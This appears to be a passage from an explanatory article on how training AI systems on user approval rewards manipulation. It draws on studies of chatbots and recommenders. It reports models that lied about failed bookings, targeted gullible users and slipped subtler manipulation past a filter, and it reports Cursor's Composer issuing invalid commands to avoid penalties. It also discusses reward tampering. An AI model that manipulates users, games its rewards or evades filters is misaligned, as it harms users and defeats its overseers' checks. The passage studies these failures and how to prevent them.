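dA/dθ = Σ p(y; θ) · a(y) · d log p(y; θ)/dθ.

Fine-tuning on the liked answers follows the slope

Σ pₖ(y) · a(y) · d log p(y; θ)/dθ.

The only difference between the two expressions is that the second uses the probabilities of the model version that generated the logged conversations. At the start of the run, the model is still that version, so the two slopes are equal and the first training step is exactly a step of online reinforcement learning on approval. Later steps use slightly outdated conversations until the next log replaces them. A series of offline runs therefore amounts to online learning with delayed feedback.

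The mathematics scores that Lanchantin and colleagues report suggest that a moderate delay in updating the model that writes the training responses does little harm. The original model solved 47 percent of a set of 500 problems. Training it offline, only on responses the original model had written, raised this to 54 percent. Switching to the latest version to write new responses raised it to 59 percent, whether the switch happened at every step (online training) or every 100 steps. A company that retrains once a month may take far more than 100 steps between logs, so its results could fall between the offline and online ones.

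### Ten rounds of liked answers

Suppose 2 percent of the chatbot's answers are manipulative. For example, a reader wants to hear that a risky investment will pay off, so the chatbot says it is certain to. Readers like 90 percent of the manipulative answers and 60 percent of the others. Each round of retraining then multiplies the odds of a manipulative answer by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

| Rounds of retraining | Manipulative answers | Average approval |
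|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 76.2% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 89.6% |

An engineer who compared two neighbouring versions early on would hardly notice the change, and the approval rate would show steady improvement throughout.

A company can't protect itself just by retraining less often, because a stronger training method can produce the same shift toward manipulative answers from the first log alone. After n rounds, the probability of answer y, pₙ(y), is proportional to p₀(y) · a(y)ⁿ, where a(y) is the rate at which users like that answer, and the first log is enough to estimate a(y). In 10,000 conversations, about 200 answers would be manipulative, and they would get 180 likes where the same number of ordinary answers would get 120, a difference far too large to be chance.

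Instead of imitating the liked answers, engineers can fit a reward r(y) to the likes and train the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β · (distance from the original chatbot),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If r(y) is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is 0.1, this equals p₀(y) · a(y)¹⁰, so one run on one log produces a chatbot that manipulates 54 percent of the time. With β at 0.05 the figure is 98.5 percent.

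*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) proves a general version of this equivalence. It considers image generators that offer users several pictures and are retrained on the ones users pick. When users choose from a very large number of pictures, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with β = 1/t. If developers train only on the picked pictures, the model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs it could produce at the start.

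This last condition matters for safety. In the formula, an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, however much readers would have liked it. But real language models generalise, so training on mild flattery may make stronger flattery possible, and the next log will then record how readers react to it. Repeated rounds therefore give a strong optimiser information that a single log can't.

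Ferbach and colleagues also study retraining on a mixture of picked outputs and fixed reference data. In the chatbot example, manipulation levels off at about 4 percent if half of each month's training data consists of answers from the original chatbot, and at about 71 percent if only a tenth does. Manipulation stays rare in this example as long as liked answers make up less than about two thirds of the data, because the growth factor of 1.5 then falls below 1.

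### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens to real language models in such a loop. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and repeated the following steps until the reward stopped rising:

1. The current model holds 160 conversations for each environment, all with different starting situations.
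2. A second language model plays the user and rates the responses from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The model trains on these examples with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which makes responses marked good more probable and responses marked bad less so.

Each pass through step 4 is offline training on a fixed log. The selection is much stricter than in the thumbs-up example. A trick that appears in one of 160 conversations and gets a top rating makes up a tenth of the positive examples. Imitating all liked answers would have raised its share from 0.6 to about 0.9 percent.

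The four environments reward different kinds of bad behaviour. In *therapy-talk*, users describe a problem such as gambling or drug use and want someone to approve of it. In *booking-assistance*, the model tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. In *action-advice*, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In *political-questions*, users like responses that match their own opinions.

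Harmful behaviour emerged in all four models within a few iterations and became more extreme with further training. The therapy model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever. The booking model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or raised doubts about whether the user should travel. The advice model stopped mentioning the drawbacks of harmful actions, and many more users then took those actions. The political model, which had flattered users from the start, came to agree with even the most extreme views.

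These models influence users in different ways. The therapy and political models mostly tell users what they already want to hear. The booking model gives them false beliefs, and the advice model changes what they do, which raises the rating. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" rather than feedback tampering because they see the models as exploiting flaws in how users give feedback, not altering the users' standards.

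They also tried imitating only the top-rated conversations, without negative examples, which is close to the simple calculation above. This gave similar results, but training was slower and less reliable.

### Targeting two percent of users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is plausible for the booking errors, which users can't see, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Background notes implied that "gameable" users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rated encouragement highly. The notes described the other users as independent, and those users preferred good advice.

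Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98 percent appropriate answers. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users got smaller.

Such a small minority is enough because a chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, so the approval formula applies separately to each group of users the model can recognise. Suppose gameable users like a manipulative answer 90 percent of the time and other users like it 20 percent of the time, while both groups like honest answers 60 percent of the time. Each round of retraining then multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1.5 for gameable users and divides them by 3 for everyone else. If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, manipulation would average only 21 percent approval, and retraining would soon make it rare. The size of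 the gameable group affects how much data the model gets about those users, but not which answers the data favours.

Further tests showed that the model didn't need to be told who was gullible. In one, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the first group faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. In another test, the starting situations were identical, so the model could tell the users apart only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

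Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behaviour. Models trained in the four environments scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language, and the model trained with 2 percent gameable users showed no difference. A benchmark without cues that the user is vulnerable will not trigger the behaviour.

### Mitigations that failed or backfired

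Williams and colleagues first mixed general safety data into each iteration. Even at up to 75 percent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. In the mixture calculation, such a large share of fixed data would have kept manipulation rare, but there the fixed data consisted of answers to the same questions from the same readers. The safety datasets contained other conversations, so the model could probably still learn a separate behavior for gameable users.

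Next they had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this subtler tactic even though it had access to the hidden errors and its instructions gave concealing them as an example of deception.

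Extending the approval formula shows how this can happen. If v(y) is the probability that an answer passes the filter, each round multiplies the answer's probability by a(y) · v(y) before renormalising. Suppose users approve of a lie about the booking 90 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of such lies pass the filter, so the lie's factor is 0.09. Users approve of a gentle discouragement 80 percent of the time and 90 percent of those pass, so its factor is 0.72. An honest report of the error always passes, but users approve of it 60 percent of the time, so its factor is 0.6. The lie almost disappears within a few rounds, while the probability of the discouragement relative to the honest report grows by a fifth each round.

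In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the trained models still produced harmful ones. Williams and colleagues think the models generalised from the borderline cases that remained. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini cheated more on coding tasks after training on a log from which researchers had removed all the cheating.

The researchers also asked a therapy model to write down its reasoning before answering. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, for example by arguing that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. Nobody had trained it to reason this way. This is poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate, because the researchers had to use an unusually insistent prompt to get detailed reasoning, and such text may not reflect what produced the answer.

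### How far simulated feedback can be trusted

The researchers instructed the simulated users to favor harmful answers, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common such users are. Some of the situations are also artificial, since the booking tool always fails and harmful actions reliably lead to good experiences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and claim only that manipulation can emerge if some users give feedback like this. They didn't test the retraining loop on real people, which would have been expensive and, in these settings, hard to justify ethically.

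Some evidence suggests that real users reward answers that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, each kind of severe case occurred less than once in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said the words weren't their own.

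This is the kind of approval gap that the calculation assumes, but the data are observational, and people who ask a chatbot to make decisions about their love life may just rate more generously. In most cases, Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for harm, and they note that some people may really want to defer to a machine. They did not test what training on these ratings would do.

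### Other models and training methods

Williams and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in all of them. In independent work, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found less uniform results, reported in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and they measured how much more harmful the models' answers were to these users than to the rest.

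In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In action-advice and political-questions, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. To find the cause of the difference, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. When they told the model that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited gameable users more. Larger models became clearly safer only when the users' vulnerability was also stated openly in the notes and no longer showed in their writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but also to be better at detecting a user's wish for approval from the tone of a message.

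Safety training accounted for the protection in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But the protection was hard to assess in advance. Three of the Qwen models showed no measurable exploitation at the start of feedback training, and one of them ended up exploiting users more than the smaller Qwen models did.

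Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which in their setup compares five responses to the same prompt. They argue that this makes it harder for rare harmful answers to enter training than when KTO picks the best ten of 160 conversations. If so, training on the highest-rated conversations from a huge product log could be riskier than learning online in small steps. This inference is reasonable given how the two methods work, but they trained only with GRPO, so they did not test it directly. Their models are also small by current standards, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

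A single round of training has much weaker effects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, simulated about 20,000 therapy conversations, had the simulated users rate them, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 10,000 rated highest. In a separate test, the model deceived people 26.9 percent of the time before training and 27.9 percent after training on conversations with well-meaning users only. The rate was 30.5 percent when a tenth of the users had biased preferences, 28.8 percent when a fifth did, and 36.5 percent when all of them did. The paper emphasises the result for a tenth, but that rate is less than three points above the one for well-meaning users, and the gap shrinks when the number of biased users doubles, so it could easily be noise. The increase with all users biased is more convincing. Keeping the better half of one log is weak selection, so a modest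 effect is about what the approval formula would predict.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

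This fits the approval formula well but does not show that the thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. Memory gives a model information about which users want approval, so it may also have contributed in some cases, as the simulated experiments would suggest.

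Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reaction. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore have influenced both the training and the decision to launch.

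OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users come to regret the answers they liked. It could also make manipulation more worthwhile, just as counting clicks over a year made it worthwhile to hook calm readers.

### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has published much stronger causal evidence, though for a milder effect. People can attach a heart emoji to messages from the Meta AI chatbot, but only about one message in a thousand receives one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a log of a million conversations to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3), alongside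 fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

They randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Because users were assigned at random and the versions were otherwise trained alike, the heart reward must have caused these differences. The smaller increase in hearts is less certain than its 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percent indicates, because Han and colleagues calculated the interval as if every prompt came from a different user. The 28 percent increase is large enough that this assumption doesn't cast doubt on it.

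People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages in the log containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The goodbyes mostly coincided with the hearts rather than causing them, but the reward model didn't separate correlation from causation. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

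This was one round of training from one log, so it supports the claim that a strong optimiser doesn't need many rounds. The heart-trained versions were more cheerful, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether they changed anyone's beliefs or decisions for the worse, so the result is not evidence of manipulation as such. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and safety scores fell slightly. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where a chatbot that aims to please could do real damage.

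### A new model every five hours

By 2026 at least one company had shortened the delay to a few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on its customers' work. The system collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short partly because training on older data would raise the risk of an update pushing some behaviour past the point where it helps.

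In a live comparison, users kept 2.3 percent more of the trained Composer model's edits and sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards.

The first came from a rule for cleaning the log. Composer works by issuing commands, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. The model's own outputs had affected which records remained, as when the newspaper's engineers deleted difficult readers from their log. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the invalid commands as negative examples.

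The second involved the users. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Some of those questions were presumably useful, which makes this behaviour harder to detect than a broken command.

Cursor's explanations are more specific than OpenAI's because each includes the rule that rewarded the trick and the change that removed it. But they rest on Cursor's own interpretation of its data, without a controlled comparison like Meta's.

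Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because customers trying to get work done will notice. That is plausible for code, where a missing edit is obvious and a bad one usually breaks something. Live training offers less protection when users can't see what went wrong, as with the failed bookings, or when they are happy with an answer that harms them.

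## How choosing between model versions rewards changing the users

Suppose the newspaper's engineers stop training on readers' reactions to the chatbot and go back to the simplest recommender, which learns from last year's log to predict the next click. Its training gives no credit for later clicks. But the engineers train several versions, which happen to treat some readers differently. They test each version on a separate group of readers and keep the one that gets the most clicks.

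In the earlier example, calm readers click quality articles with probability 0.5. They click clickbait with probability 0.3 at first, and 0.9 once it has hooked them. One version shows calm readers quality articles, and another shows them clickbait. In a trial of one visit per reader, the first version wins by an average of 0.5 clicks to 0.3. With two visits, the second wins by 1.2 to 1.0, and with ten, by 8.4 to 5. After either of the longer trials, the engineers use the second version for the whole website, although no step of its training rewarded it for hooking anyone.

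The *inner loop*, training, compares parameter settings on one log that none of them can change. The *outer loop*, the trial, scores each version on data that the version has influenced, so the score is the performative risk PR(θ). For example, if two branches of the bank used forecasts of 1/3 and 0, the forecast of 0 would have the lower loss, and head office would keep the forecast that steers borrowers.

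A trial selects more strongly for influence when more versions take part. Suppose a version's accuracy is its skill at predicting readers as they were, plus a gain from having made them more predictable. Suppose also that, across versions, skill has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the gain from influence has one of 1 point. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, accuracy has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 points. The best of ten versions is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a lead of 3.4 points. Influence accounts for a fifth of the variance, so it contributes a fifth of the lead, about 0.7 points. For the best of 1,000 versions, it contributes about 1.4 points. If the engineers build each year's candidates from the last winner, and the new candidates vary as much as the old ones did, the influence accumulates.

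### Two tests with a delayed payoff

Krueger and colleagues tested whether common training algorithms behave this way. In each of their two small tests, a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes if it ignores this opportunity.

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both vary around zero:

y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²), y₂ ~ N(0, 1),

where N gives the mean and variance of a bell curve, and s is a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. The next state is 0 if the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. With ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ as the predictions, the expected squared error is

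ŷ₁² + sσ² + ŷ₂² + 1.

The best predictions for the current step are both zero. Raising ŷ₂ to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error but removes σ² from the next one, so it lowers the total error over time if σ² is greater than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope of the current error. With respect to ŷ₂, that slope is 2ŷ₂, so the updates always move ŷ₂ back towards zero.

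The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating gives the higher discounted return when the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should maximise only its current reward, which means defecting. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the agent gives up current reward to improve its future situation.

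The agent's policy is a single number that determines how likely it is to defect. The agent learns with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them.

### Adding population-based training

Without an outer loop, these learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate while models train. It runs many learners in parallel and repeats three steps after every T training steps, where T is called the interval:

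1. Score every learner. In these tests, the score was the reward, or the negative of the loss, on the last step of the interval.
2. Replace the worst 20 percent of learners with copies of the best 20 percent.
3. Make small random changes to every learner's settings.

Most tuning methods affect a model's parameters only indirectly, through its settings. Population-based training also copies the parameters many times in one run, so it can directly preserve a learner because of how that learner has influenced its data.

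With this outer loop, the same learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners with various intervals. Cooperation needed a large enough population and a short interval. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot and so earns unusually high rewards. A short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy that learner while the inner loop keeps pushing it back towards defecting.

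### Why a one-step score can favour cooperation

Cooperation appeared even when T was 1 and the outer loop scored only a single round. This is surprising, because defecting always earns more in a single round. Krueger and colleagues explain it with a population of five cooperating learners and no inner loop, in which one learner suddenly starts to defect. They describe the first two rounds, and the rest of this table follows from the rewards:

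| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Other three | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1, with no effect |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1, with no effect |
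| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2, with no effect |

From round 7 on, all five cooperate again. A new defector gets the top score for one round because it benefits from its earlier cooperation. After that, it ranks below the cooperators as long as it keeps defecting.

The outer loop exploits a correlation between a learner's present policy and its present state. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in the better state. The newspaper's trial could work the same way if the engineers counted only each reader's last visit. The clickbait version would then get 0.9 clicks from a hooked reader, and the other version would get 0.5 from a calm one.

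An outer loop can also reveal the incentive more simply, by adding up results over a longer time than the inner loop does. Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment for each mechanism to separate the two. In the first, they used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise the sum of the last T rewards. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer time scale was the cause.

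### Failure without an outer loop

The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with a discount of 0, which estimates each action's average reward so far. The agent took the action with the higher estimate, except that one time in ten it chose at random.

If both states were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its own moves doesn't see both states equally often. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time, with its estimates for both actions near −0.07. After a stretch of cooperation, occasional defections earn high rewards, which raise the estimate for defecting until the agent switches. Repeated defection then earns −1/2, which lowers the estimate until the agent switches back.

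The reported numbers fit this explanation. For both averages to be −0.07, 7 percent of cooperative moves and 57 percent of defections must follow a defection. Since the agent must switch between the two moves equally often in each direction, it would cooperate 86 percent of the time. In the failing runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted first, the agent cooperated around 80 to 90 percent of the time. The behaviour also persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

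However, Krueger and colleagues produced these failures by starting the agent in the cooperative state and giving it one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can fail in this way, but not that such failures are common.

The same correlation can exist in a fixed log. Suppose a log combines equal numbers of rounds from one player who always cooperated and another who always defected, without recording the previous moves. In this log, cooperating earns an average of 0 and defecting earns an average of −1/2. A learner that predicts only the current reward would cooperate, even though it never acted and no outer loop selected it. If the log recorded the previous move and covered both actions in each state, the learner could learn that defecting earns more in the current round. A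 newspaper's log has the same problem if each editor always favoured one kind of story and the records don't show what readers had seen before.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation picks a user, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article. That type of user then becomes more interested in the type of article at the top. They also become more likely to return, by an amount that depends on how much they like such articles.

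The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site. In the trials with population-based training, the outer loop copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster in these trials, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. In typical runs, a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

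More accurate recommenders might change users more even without an incentive to do so, because they keep showing people what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the changes at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change than ordinary training only above 60 percent accuracy, and with less change at low accuracy. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The data fit that explanation, but accuracy is partly a result of changing users, since users are easier to predict when a site has only one type. The 60 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that learners need a certain level of ability to exploit the incentive.

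Recommendations change users by design in the simulation, so we can't use it to estimate how much real readers would change. The results also depended on the mix of user types changing faster than users' interests, and on the types being about equally common at the start.

### Swapping the learners' environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's score comparisons, no learner revisits a copy before the next comparison.

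With context swapping, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma still earns its extra 1/2, but the loss of 1 falls on the next learner to enter that copy. Since the outer loop ranks learners against one another, the defector benefits from both its own gain and the other learner's loss. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

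In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the news site start with the same users but diverge as the learners influence them, so a recommender that suits one copy may work poorly in the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, all copies keep the same rules and have the same best current move.

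Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the news simulation with 100 random seeds and found that context swapping could increase the drift in users' preferences. Swapping slowed learning at first, so preferences drifted less. Later, the varied experience made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further than they did without swapping. They also point out that learners eventually return to copies they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

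Another of their experiments gives the clearest evidence that the outer loop caused some of the drift. They trained each recommender as before, but calculated the population-based training scores as if users still had their original preferences. This reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because simulated users always become more interested in what they see.

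### A/B tests as outer loops

Companies also run outer loops when they choose between versions by testing them on users. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. OpenAI tests promising ChatGPT models on a small number of users before release, and looks at the users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they use the product.

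The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 went through this kind of selection. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to report that engineers created many versions and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. HH became the April update, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it did too much to prolong conversations.

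This shows that OpenAI selected a model partly by how users behaved after earlier conversations with it. Nobody has published evidence that HH won by changing its users. Users may have returned because they liked it from the start or because the first conversations created a habit, and either could produce the same return rate. Moving both groups to the same model after the test would have helped distinguish these explanations, because a difference that persisted would suggest that the users had changed.

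Some deployment metrics do register changes in users. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a study of ads on Google search, developed experiments to measure how users' tendency to click on ads changes over time. That tendency depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, so a long-term metric favoured better ads. Selecting for changes in users can therefore help them when the changes reflect good experiences. A metric that counts only clicks or visits doesn't distinguish these changes from compulsive habits.

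OpenAI's outer loop is much weaker than population-based training with 1,000 learners. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If it tested five candidates for each update, the best would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. But a company's goals can push many decisions in the same direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Engineers who choose features, training data and models to meet such a goal act as an outer loop, even if no program ranks the versions. It is unknown whether this goal led them to favour versions that changed users.

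### Tests in which versions share data

Many A/B tests complicate this selection because both versions keep training on the same pool of new data. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) describe a field experiment in which one group of users got more recently published content. The other group's recommendation algorithm stayed the same, but those users also began to consume more recent content. Their explanation is that data from the first group had trained the second group's recommender. The experimenters had assigned whole countries to each version to limit the chance that friends influenced one another.

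Sharing data can also make the worse version win. Li and colleagues model recommenders that repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs. A greedy recommender always picks the option that has done best so far, so it may never discover a better one on its own. In a shared test, its rival tries other options, and the greedy recommender uses the results without exploring itself. It can therefore win the test and then do badly once it serves everyone. A recommender that explores too much still loses, which is the correct result. To detect the problem, Li and colleagues suggest giving the apparent winner more users in stages and checking whether overall results get worse.

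Pooling data resembles context swapping, though this is an inference that Li and colleagues did not test. If one version gets fewer clicks now in order to collect more useful data, the other version benefits from that data too, so the test understates the first version's advantage. Keeping the data separate would make the comparison more accurate, but would also give each version the full benefit of data it had made easier to predict. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead proposes weighting each training record based on how likely it is to come from one version or the other. Pooling does not protect against a version that changes its own users' habits, because those users usually stay with that version throughout the test.

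### Choosing a checkpoint

Engineers make a similar choice within a single training run when they decide which checkpoint to release. A live trial would reward checkpoints for influencing readers, just as it rewards separate versions, so Bengio and colleagues allow only measurements on the fixed dataset.

A comparison on a fixed log can still reward past influence on users if the log is recent. Suppose the newspaper compares its current recommender with a new one on this year's records. The current recommender chose this year's front pages, so the readers who stayed are those who liked its choices, and their tastes may have moved towards what it showed them. This earlier influence gives it an advantage on that log, even though neither recommender can change the records during the comparison.

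## Ways to learn from influenced feedback without rewarding the influence

Because readers and news change, the newspaper's engineers can't keep training on the same old log. They need recent records, and the recommender and chatbot have helped to produce nearly all of them. Some remedies have fallen short. Filtering user feedback let subtler manipulation through, context swapping only weakened the incentive, and counterfactual oracles learn only from the few answers that nobody reads. Other methods change how training assigns credit, so that a system can learn from influenced data without being rewarded for the influence.

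Such a method *removes* an incentive if influence can no longer raise the score that training maximises. If influence still raises the recorded score but the training updates don't reinforce it, the method only *hides* the incentive. The incentive then returns when engineers use the recorded score for something else, such as choosing between versions of the model.

### Rating an action the system did not take

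*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an agent can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. In its method, people rate an action by how good it is overall, including its later consequences. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, called the *query*. Training then uses the rating to adjust the query's probability.

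Suppose a coding assistant can either do honest work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the rating program, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 5 to the next rating the program records. In ordinary training the assistant gets a rating for the action it took, so tampering earns 5 and honest work earns 1.

With decoupled approval, suppose the assistant tampers 10 percent of the time. The extra 5 points then arrive in 10 percent of steps, whichever action the query is about. The recorded ratings average

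tampering: 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

honest work: 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5.

Honest work wins by 1, which is the difference between the deserved ratings. If the assistant tampered 90 percent of the time, the averages would be 4.5 and 5.5, and honest work would still win by 1.

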